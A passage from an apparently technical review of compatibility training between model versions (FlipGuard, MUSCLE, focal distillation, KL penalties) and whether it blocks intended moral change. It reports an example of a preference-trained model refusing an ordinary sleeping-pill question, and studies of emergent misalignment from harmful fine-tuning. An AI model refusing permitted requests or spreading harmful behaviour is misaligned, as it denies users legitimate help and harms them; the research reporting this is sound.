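MUSCLE works only if both versions divide text into the same tokens, which rules out an update such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the new model could inherit the old one's biases, a risk they did not test. In moral advice, such as a paragraph about a broken promise, the word "wrong" may be the only token that states the verdict, and MUSCLE's loss gives it no more weight than any other. The new model could match most of the old wording and still reverse the verdict, so a developer would need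 to give the verdict more weight.

### Compatibility in preference training

The methods above need a correct label or text. Much of a language model's moral behaviour probably comes from a different kind of training, in which people or other models compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In PPO, one common method, a separate reward model learns to predict these choices and then scores the language model's answers. Another method, DPO, uses no reward model and directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

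PPO usually penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model, whether or not the change improves an answer. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a further penalty only where an answer seems to have got worse. In one of its examples, the starting model gives ordinary instructions for taking sleeping pills, but after preference training the model refuses to answer, as if the question were dangerous.

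In their experiments, the old model is the one before preference training and the new model is the one after it. FlipGuard's test for a negative flip depends on the method:

- With PPO, both models answer the question. The case counts as a flip if the reward model scores the old answer higher by more than a small margin ε, which they set at 0.1.
- With DPO, the case counts as a flip if the old model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the new model does.

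The DPO test follows from how DPO defines reward. The reward for an answer is a multiple of the logarithm of its probability, plus terms that are the same for both models. Subtracting one model's reward from the other's cancels those terms, so the difference depends only on the two probabilities.

If the test finds a flip, training adds a penalty:

total loss = preference loss + γ × (−ln(probability the new model gives the better answer))

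The better answer is the one the old model wrote under PPO, and the chosen answer in the data under DPO. Suppose the reward model scores the old model's advice about a broken promise at 4.6 and the new model's at 4.2. The gap of 0.4 exceeds the margin, so training makes the old advice more probable. If the new advice scored 4.55, the gap would be within the margin and training would not make this adjustment. The weight γ was only 0.01 in most of the experiments, because a large weight would overwhelm the preference training.

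One of the four datasets, CVALUES, tests the values of Chinese language models. The criteria for judging answers include treating disabled people as equals and not stigmatising depression. Llama 3 70B, a larger language model, compared the old and new answers.

| Training | New answer worse (NFR) | New answer better |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.6% | 55.7% |
| PPO with the penalty on every case | 22.7% | 55.7% |
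| PPO with FlipGuard | 18.7% | 59.6% |
| DPO | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| DPO with the penalty on every case | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| DPO with FlipGuard | 31.3% | 50.8% |

The PPO result is more informative than the DPO result. With PPO, FlipGuard prevented about a quarter of the negative flips, and the new answers won more often than before. The improvement was larger with DPO, but part of it came from fixing failed training. Zhu and colleagues report that DPO quickly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions on this dataset, and that they raised γ from 0.01 to 1 to prevent this.

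The measured NFR depends heavily on the judge. After DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, NFR was 55.9% according to a reward model, 39.9% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% according to Llama 3. Some of the gap comes from the counting rules, since a negative flip counted under the language models only if they preferred the old answer in two comparisons. FlipGuard lowered all three figures, but it did not always increase the number of better answers. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, it lowered DPO's NFR from 32.2% to 28.3% according to GPT-4 Turbo, but the share of answers that improved also fell, from 50.0% to 44.1%.

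These flips are also not strictly moral reversals. In one published example from CVALUES, the answer to a question about the use of studying ancient scripts became vaguer after preference training. An answer can score lower for vagueness while its moral verdict stays the same. It can also reverse its verdict and score just as well, and then FlipGuard does nothing. To protect verdicts, a developer would need a reward model that scores them separately from style and detail. That reward model would then serve as the answer key. If it gave higher scores to strict verdicts about promises, FlipGuard would protect the old model's strict answers and let its lenient ones change.

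*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is too imprecise. It proposes a conditional version, CoKL, and reports a good balance between keeping old abilities and learning new ones in models of several sizes.

### Combining the two models after training

A developer can also train the new model normally and combine it with the old one afterwards. One way is to average their parameters:

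combined parameters = *a* × old parameters + (1 − *a*) × new parameters

*RAGFlip* (2026) credits Schumann and colleagues with averaging the old and new models' parameters to reduce negative flips while keeping the new model's gains. Averaging doesn't always work. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) averaged a general Qwen2.5 model with a version trained further on programming, and the averaged model forgot at least as much as the programming version. The paper suggests that the two sets of parameters may have been too far apart. Averaging also requires both versions to have the same design, so it suits a revision of an existing model better than a new generation.

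Other methods keep both models running. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* describes a method in which the new model generates several answers and the old model selects one. For moral advice, the new model could write five replies and the developer could send the one the old model rates most probable. This needs no reference answers, but it favours replies the old model would have been likely to write, whether or not they are right.

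Sending only risky cases to the old model takes less computation, but those cases are hard to identify without knowing the right answers. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested possible warning signs on five updates to small open models. These included the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the two versions' outputs differed. Low confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions and usually sufficient on simple arithmetic, while differences between the versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. Combining several measures of difference rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

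A one-word moral verdict is most like a multiple-choice answer, so low confidence is the obvious signal to try for detecting negative flips. Sheng and Lu tested it on MMLU-Pro. Among questions the old model had got right, the new model was less confident on a randomly chosen flipped question than on a randomly chosen other question 82–85% of the time. Across all questions the figure was only 59–63%, where chance would give 50%. A model is often also unsure of questions its predecessor got wrong, and those cannot be negative flips.

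Comparing the two models' probabilities has the same limitation. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, a large difference identified negative flips almost perfectly, because any change from a correct answer is a loss. Across all questions, the success rate fell to 67–77%, since a large difference could equally mean a correction. Running both models on moral cases would reveal every reversed verdict, but the developer would still have to decide which verdict to keep.

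Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, choosing those cases by one measure of difference caught 12 of the 45 negative flips on arithmetic problems. But the old model got about 16 other problems wrong that the new one would have solved, so accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Choosing them by low confidence would have caught 18 of the 45 flips. In an update to Google's Gemma, using a similar measure of difference fixed 5 of 17 flips on programming problems and lost about two right answers, while using low confidence caught none. Sheng and Lu chose these examples and signals after seeing the results, so a developer should expect worse results on a new update.

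A model can also decline to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* keeps a single model and adds a rule for when it should withhold its answer. The rule uses a threshold, set on separate test images, that limits how many formerly correct answers the system may lose. A model that gives moral advice could similarly withhold a verdict when the risk of a flip seems high. Someone who used to get an answer about a broken promise would then get none, which is a smaller change than getting a reproach.

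### What the methods would need for moral verdicts

The table shows what a developer would have to supply for each method.

| Method | Standard of correctness | What it needs from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on right answers | Reference verdicts | Its verdicts on the training cases |
| Focal distillation | Reference verdicts | Its logits for every possible verdict |
| ELODI | Reference verdicts | Nothing if it had the same training, otherwise its logits |
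| Margin-preserving training | Reference verdicts, revised if new options change them | Its logits and its list of possible verdicts |
| MUSCLE | Reference texts | Its probabilities for every token, with a shared vocabulary |
| FlipGuard with PPO | A reward model | A written answer to each question |
| FlipGuard with DPO | Pairs of chosen and rejected answers | The probability it gives each chosen answer |
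| Averaging parameters | Test cases for choosing the mixture | Its parameters, with the same design |
| Sending risky cases back | Test cases for setting the rule | A running copy |

A company replacing its own model normally has everything listed in the last column. An outside developer who builds on a commercial model may see only its written answers. Those answers are enough to put extra weight on right answers, to use FlipGuard with PPO, and to send cases back to the old model while it remains available. The other methods need probabilities or parameters that the company may not share.

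Contested cases are harder to label, because the reference verdict depends on whom the developer asks. Focal distillation could use shares of opinion instead of a single answer, giving each case a weight of α + β*q*, where *q* is the share of people who endorse the old model's verdict. With Yan and colleagues' settings, a verdict that everyone endorses would get a weight of 6, one with 60% support a weight of 4, and one that nobody endorses a weight of 1. This would reduce the penalty for departing from the old model on disputed verdicts, but the ordinary loss would also have to use shares of opinion, or it would still push the new model towards one side.

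A developer without reference verdicts might use the old model's own verdicts instead. The old model would then count as correct on every case, so every case would get the full weight of α + β. Focal distillation would become ordinary distillation, which trains the new model to copy the old model's moral mistakes as strongly as its good judgments.

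## Whether compatibility training blocks wanted moral change

Suppose a developer decides that the old model excused broken promises too easily. The new model should answer "wrong" when the excuse is poor, as with the lift to the food bank, and keep answering "acceptable" when someone stops to help an injured cyclist. Compatibility training can protect the cyclist verdict, but it could hold back the food-bank verdict in three ways:

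- The answer key may still list the old verdict, so training treats the change as an error.
- The penalty may make the new model copy the old one on every case, including those the old one got wrong.
- The penalty may cover only verdicts worth keeping, but spill over to similar cases because the model uses the same parameters for both.

A developer can update a key and narrow a penalty, but has less control over which parameters a model shares between cases.

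### Outdated reference answers

Compatibility training makes an outdated answer key more harmful when the developer has revised only part of it. Suppose the training data contain 100 cases in which someone breaks a promise and gives a poor excuse, and the old model answered "acceptable" in all of them. The developer relabels 60 as "wrong" and overlooks the other 40. Without compatibility training, a model that cannot tell the two groups apart would learn to answer "wrong" with a probability of 60%, so its usual verdict would change from "acceptable" to "wrong".

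The penalty that Bansal and colleagues proposed gives extra weight λ to cases the old model got right. According to the half-revised key, those are the 40 overlooked cases. With λ = 2, they count three times, or as much as 120 ordinary cases. The model then learns to answer "wrong" with a probability of only 60/180, or 33%, and the old verdict survives. In general, the verdict changes only if

share of labels revised > (1 + λ) / (2 + λ)

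The threshold is 50% without the penalty, 75% with λ = 2 and 86% with λ = 5. If the developer revises all 100 labels, the old model counts as wrong on all of them and the extra weight disappears. This happens only if the developer also rechecks the old model's answers against the revised labels, because a list of correct answers saved from an earlier test would still give the old verdicts extra weight.

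Keys can also go out of date because society changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use mathematical models and simulations to study how norms might develop in a population that uses AI often. They warn of value lock-in, in which AI systems that do not adapt help keep older values in place. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, notes that a newly preferred answer may conflict with a norm the model learned earlier. The developer then has to decide which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in some settings. The developer has to do this before using a compatibility penalty, because the penalty depends on a key that already contains the answer.

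### Copying the old model's mistakes

Focal distillation penalises departures from the old model on every case, with a weight of 6 where the old model was correct and 1 where it was incorrect. Even the lower weight can stop a reversal. Suppose a case has two possible verdicts and the old model's logits are 2 for "acceptable" and 0 for "wrong", so it answers "acceptable" with a probability of 88%. The revised reference answer is "wrong". If the new model were trained on this case alone, the combined loss would be lowest when it still answered "acceptable" with a probability of 66%.

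For such a case, the verdict reverses only if

gap between the old logits < 1 / base weight

With a base weight of 1, this protects any verdict, right or wrong, that the old model gave with a probability above 73%. The old model's most confident mistakes are therefore the hardest to correct. A real network fits many cases at once, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

Published image data give some idea of its size. Yan and colleagues reported error rates and NFR but not PFR, which follows from the accuracy identity:

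PFR = NFR + old error − new error

For the ordinary upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, this gives 4.89% + 30.24% − 25.85% = 9.28%. Every PFR in the table is derived the same way, for three ImageNet updates that all start from ResNet-18.

| New model | Training | NFR | Derived PFR | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 again | Ordinary | 6.44% | 6.39% | −0.05 points |
| ResNet-18 again | Focal distillation | 2.35% | 2.12% | −0.23 points |
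| ResNet-18 again | Extra weight on right answers | 5.72% | 6.62% | +0.90 points |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 4.89% | 9.28% | +4.39 points |
| ResNet-50 | Focal distillation | 2.92% | 6.63% | +3.71 points |
| ResNet-50 | Extra weight on right answers | 3.78% | 9.61% | +5.83 points |
| DenseNet-161 | Ordinary | 4.03% | 11.41% | +7.38 points |
| DenseNet-161 | Focal distillation | 2.56% | 8.97% | +6.41 points |
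| DenseNet-161 | Extra weight on right answers | 3.28% | 11.92% | +8.64 points |

Focal distillation removed two thirds of the positive flips when the new model was another ResNet-18, and 29% of them when it was a ResNet-50. Many of the removed flips were random variation. A second ResNet-18 is no better than the first, so its positive flips are due to chance, and losing them does not make the model worse overall.

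The ResNet-50 upgrade changed some predictions by chance and others through real improvement. Focal distillation removed 2.65 points of positive flips (corrected mistakes) and 1.97 points of negative flips (new mistakes). If chance produces both kinds equally often, it could account for up to 1.97 points of the lost corrections. The remaining 0.68 points are 15% of the original accuracy gain. The same calculation for DenseNet-161 gives 13%. These percentages are net losses, so focal distillation could have blocked more corrections than they indicate, with the difference offset by fewer new mistakes.

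These figures come from image classification, where the labels stayed the same and the old model's mistakes were scattered over 1,000 categories, so they don't measure moral change. A developer who wants stricter verdicts about promises is trying to change many related answers in the same direction. That could make the change easier to learn, because many examples support it, or harder, because the penalty works against it in each one. Fewer mistakes on other topics would not make up for a new model that keeps excusing broken promises.

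Echterhoff and colleagues also measured positive flips directly when they compared copying rules on PIQA. Copying the old model at every token lowered the positive flip rate (PFR) by 0.82 points, and copying it only where it was right lowered PFR by 0.60 points. The rule they chose, which copies the old model only where the new one is currently wrong, raised PFR by 0.54 points. A penalty that doesn't train the new model to copy the old model's mistakes can therefore still reduce corrections, which would happen if its effect spread from one case to another.

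### Spill-over between similar cases

A one-parameter model shows how this could happen. It scores a broken promise by adding a general leniency parameter θ to the strength of the excuse, and outputs "acceptable" if the total is positive. Helping the cyclist has a strength of 2, and the lift to the food bank has a strength of 0. In the old model θ is +1, so the scores are 3 and 1 and both verdicts are "acceptable". A θ of −0.5 fits the new training data best and gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The cyclist verdict stays the same and the food-bank verdict becomes "wrong", as the developer wants.

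Now add a penalty of weight *w* for changing the score of the cyclist case alone. That score moves exactly as much as θ does, so training minimises

(θ + 0.5)² + *w*(θ − 1)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = (*w* − 0.5) / (1 + *w*)

| Penalty weight *w* | θ | Cyclist verdict | Food-bank verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | acceptable | wrong |
| 0.25 | −0.2 | acceptable | wrong |
| 0.5 | 0 | acceptable | undecided |
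| 1 | 0.25 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 5 | 0.75 | acceptable | acceptable |

When *w* is 0.5 or higher, the food-bank verdict never reverses, even though the penalty doesn't apply to that case and the cyclist verdict was never at risk. The problem is that the penalty preserves the old score, while the developer cares only about the verdict.

The threshold depends on how strongly the data support the change. If the best-fit score is −*b* instead of −0.5, the verdict reverses only when the penalty weight *w* is less than *b*. If the score is the log-odds of "acceptable", a case that 60% of annotators call wrong has a best-fit score of −0.4, and one that 95% call wrong has a best-fit score of −2.9. A penalty of weight 1 would block the change on the contested case and allow it on the nearly unanimous one. By this reasoning, increasing the penalty would block changes on contested cases first.

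A larger model that could also adjust the strength of the cyclist's excuse could raise it from 2 to 3.5 while lowering θ to −0.5. This would keep the cyclist score at 3 and still reverse the food-bank verdict. Language models have billions of parameters, so such solutions usually exist, but training may not find them.

The image data suggest that a compatibility penalty can also prevent corrections to mistakes it doesn't target. Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with the distillation penalty applied only to training images the old model had labelled correctly. NFR fell by 18%, but the derived PFR fell by 38%, from 6.39% to 3.97%, so the new model corrected far fewer of the old model's mistakes on the test images. Many of the lost corrections would have been due to chance, as in the other retraining results, but the error rate also rose by 1.2 points.

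Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a related effect in language models. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash, before it had learned to follow instructions, on 10,000 prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash picked up Pro's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Removing the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect. The habit disappeared when the researchers kept those prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that didn't have it.

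A developer who leaves the food-bank cases out of the compatibility set may therefore still get the old verdict. Including them with the new answer would probably work better. The experiment was about a quirk that passed between models through written answers, so it is indirect evidence about moral verdicts and numerical penalties.

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports that a single targeted edit to a model could shift its moral behaviour across many other scenarios. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, changed individual values, such as tradition or security, and found that the model's other values changed little. But they steered the models with prompts, which leave the parameters unchanged, so their result does not show that training can be equally precise.

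### Why the loss may be small

The penalty that gives extra weight to right answers does not copy the old model. Its target is still the reference answer, so it does not directly penalise cases with revised labels. In all three ImageNet updates in the table, it lowered NFR by 11% to 23% and left PFR slightly higher than ordinary training did. Focal distillation prevented more negative flips but also lost more corrections. On the iNaturalist photographs, however, the extra weight made both measures worse, with the derived PFR falling from 7.4% to 6.3% and NFR rising.

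Results from language models are also fairly encouraging. The same identity gives the change in PFR for the 12 comparisons that Echterhoff and colleagues published on multiple-choice and arithmetic tests. PFR rose in nine of them, by up to 2.7 points, and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 3.1 points, in the arithmetic update where the old model had solved almost none of the problems. Part of the improvement may come from extra training, because MUSCLE keeps training an adapter that has already finished its ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from the two versions.

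A modest penalty also reduces accuracy very little in many experiments, including those of Bansal and colleagues. This small drop is weak evidence that wanted changes get through, because completely blocking a change that affects 20 of 1,000 test cases lowers accuracy by only two percentage points.

### When a model's values change during training

The effect of a penalty also depends on when a developer applies it. After learning from large amounts of text, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to reproduce example answers to instructions, and then preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took during both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive,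 neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When a small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model became more supportive of immigration instead. Neither dataset was designed mainly to teach views on immigration.

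Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed these positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets rarely took different positions, so the models had little to learn from them. They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer, and trained models to prefer one side or the other. The table shows the results on immigration for the Llama model previously trained on WildChat.

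| Method | Penalty for leaving the starting model | Rise in support when training favoured it | Rise in opposition when training favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Separate term in the loss | 0 points | 8 points |
| DPO | Built into the loss | 53 points | 46 points |
| SimPO | None | 15 points | 2 points |

The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty. Their better evidence is that the answers changed less when they increased the penalty's weight. The comparison between methods is weaker evidence because a poor reward model could also have kept PPO from changing the answers. In addition, SimPO barely increased opposition despite having no such penalty, while DPO has one and changed the answers most.

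PPO did not always preserve a model's stances. In the Llama model trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition on economic and social policy by 54 points. The published tables list exactly the same changes for a Qwen model, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. Until someone resolves this, the WildChat model's result should not be treated as typical of PPO.

The mathematics of this kind of training explains why the weight matters. If training reaches its ideal solution, then for every answer

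new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With two possible verdicts, the usual verdict reverses only if

reward for the new verdict − reward for the old verdict > β × ln(old odds)

Suppose the old model calls the food-bank case acceptable 90% of the time (odds of nine to one), and the reward model scores "wrong" 0.3 points higher. With β = 0.1, the threshold for reversing the verdict is 0.22, so the verdict changes, but with β = 0.2 the threshold is 0.44 and the verdict stays. If the old model answered "acceptable" 99% of the time, even β = 0.1 would block the change.

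*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) derives a more general limit from the same formula. The KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities differ from those of its starting point, cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by β. This limit applies to the ideal solution, and a model that trains for too long can exceed it.

However, ordinary preference training normally starts from the new model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the previous release. If fine-tuning has already made the model stricter about promises, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point helps preserve that change. The penalty blocks moral change between releases only if the developer uses the old release as the starting point or reference.

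A compatibility penalty during supervised fine-tuning could have more effect. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests that included ethical dilemmas, unsafe requests and opportunities to cheat. The researchers caution that other model families and future versions of Gemini may differ.

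### What happens when a penalty opposes new behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from research on a different problem. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as subtly bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty for diverging from the original model would prevent this, and whether it would also stop the model from learning what the training data taught.

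| What the training taught | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 37% | 48% |
| Algebra with the meanings of +, −, × and ÷ swapped | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Answering questions in Faroese | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School arithmetic | 90.7% | 87.7% |
| Subtly harmful answers in four subjects | 35.7% | 19.2% |

The range for swapped symbols covers three levels of difficulty. The last row is the average share of answers that a language-model judge rated harmful on new questions in the same subjects. Most results come from a single training run of Qwen2.5-7B with one penalty weight. The arithmetic result is an average of three runs of a smaller model.

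The penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped symbols but did not hinder it from learning Faroese, although the original model scored zero or close to it on both. This is probably because the model already had confident answers to the algebra problems and had to reverse them. Reversing a moral verdict is similar in that the same question has to get the opposite answer. But a model that calls the food-bank case acceptable may already assign some probability to "wrong", so the change could be easier than relearning the symbols.

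The harmful answers are the closest available stand-in for a change in values, although no responsible developer would want this change. The penalty prevented about 90% of the spread to unrelated questions, but it also prevented about half of the change that the data taught directly. If the data had taught stricter verdicts about promises, the same penalty might have kept other verdicts stable but blocked about half of the intended change.

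This penalty applied to the same examples that taught the new behaviour, so the experiment tests whether the model can copy that behaviour, not whether it spreads to other questions. A compatibility penalty that left out revised cases might do much less harm. Kaczér and colleagues also found an alternative to the penalty: mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, selected as those that badly behaved models reproduced least well. This cut the spread of the taught behaviour to unrelated questions by 94% and left the behaviour itself intact. The model could still learn the swapped symbols, though it gave incoherent answers more often than with the penalty.

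For moral verdicts, a developer could train on the revised judgments together with examples of judgments that should stay the same, such as the cyclist case. This training would use reference answers instead of the old model's probabilities, so the new model would not copy old mistakes unless the reference answers contained them.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to change a list of moral verdicts both with and without a compatibility penalty. The main requirement for such an experiment is to write the list before training. Otherwise, a researcher could look at the new model's reversals and then decide which to call intended.

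A test of wanted change can take much of its design from existing work on model editing. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote more than 1,200 changes in advance, each with an original judgment and a new one. In one, keeping promises goes from demonstrating "reliability" to demonstrating "self-rigidity". They measure how often the edited model gives the new judgment, whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded, and whether its judgments on neighbouring topics stay the same. Many of their changes are deliberately odd, such as describing cheating in an exam as "creativity", so the test would need more realistic ones.

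*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) also sets its targets in advance, without assuming that any of them is morally correct. An experiment on compatibility could do the same by using what the developer intended as its target, without judging whether the developer was right.

A researcher could choose 200 cases whose verdict should change and 800 whose verdict should stay. The stable cases should include close neighbours of the changing ones, such as promises broken for good reasons. Training examples and test cases should be different, and the test should ask each question several times. The researcher would then train the new model in several ways from the same starting point, with several random seeds:

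1. Ordinary training on the revised key.
2. The same training with a penalty for leaving the old model on every case.
3. The same training with a penalty only on cases the old model got right under the revised key.
4. Training with part of the key left unrevised, once with the penalty and once without.

The main result would be

share of intended changes achieved = listed cases with the new verdict / all listed cases

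The researcher would report this beside NFR, because a missed change does not count as a negative flip under the revised key. The table gives invented results for the first three kinds of training.

| Training | Intended changes achieved | NFR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 of 200 (80%) | 4.0% |
| Penalty on every case | 90 of 200 (45%) | 2.0% |
| Penalty only where the old model was right | 150 of 200 (75%) | 2.5% |

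Here the penalty on every case would have blocked 70 changes that ordinary training achieved. Most of the loss would come from copying, since the narrower penalty allowed 60 of those changes. The remaining gap of five percentage points could be due to spill-over or chance. With 200 cases in each group, treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about eight points. Using more cases, or comparing the same cases across training methods, would narrow the margin.

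Ordinary training, without the compatibility penalty, is an essential control because an intended change can fail even then. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that further training tends to return models to behaviour they learned during pretraining. If ordinary training achieved only 80% of the intended changes, the penalty would not explain the missing 20%. The researcher should also train a version without the moral revisions to see how many of the listed verdicts would have changed anyway.

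The experiment would be more useful if it were run in both directions, once making the model stricter about promises and once making it more lenient. If a model already tends towards strict verdicts, a penalty could look harmless in a test that only makes the model stricter. Repeating the tests with several penalty weights would show how many intended changes the penalty blocks for each reduction in NFR. A short period of unrelated training afterwards would show whether the changes last.
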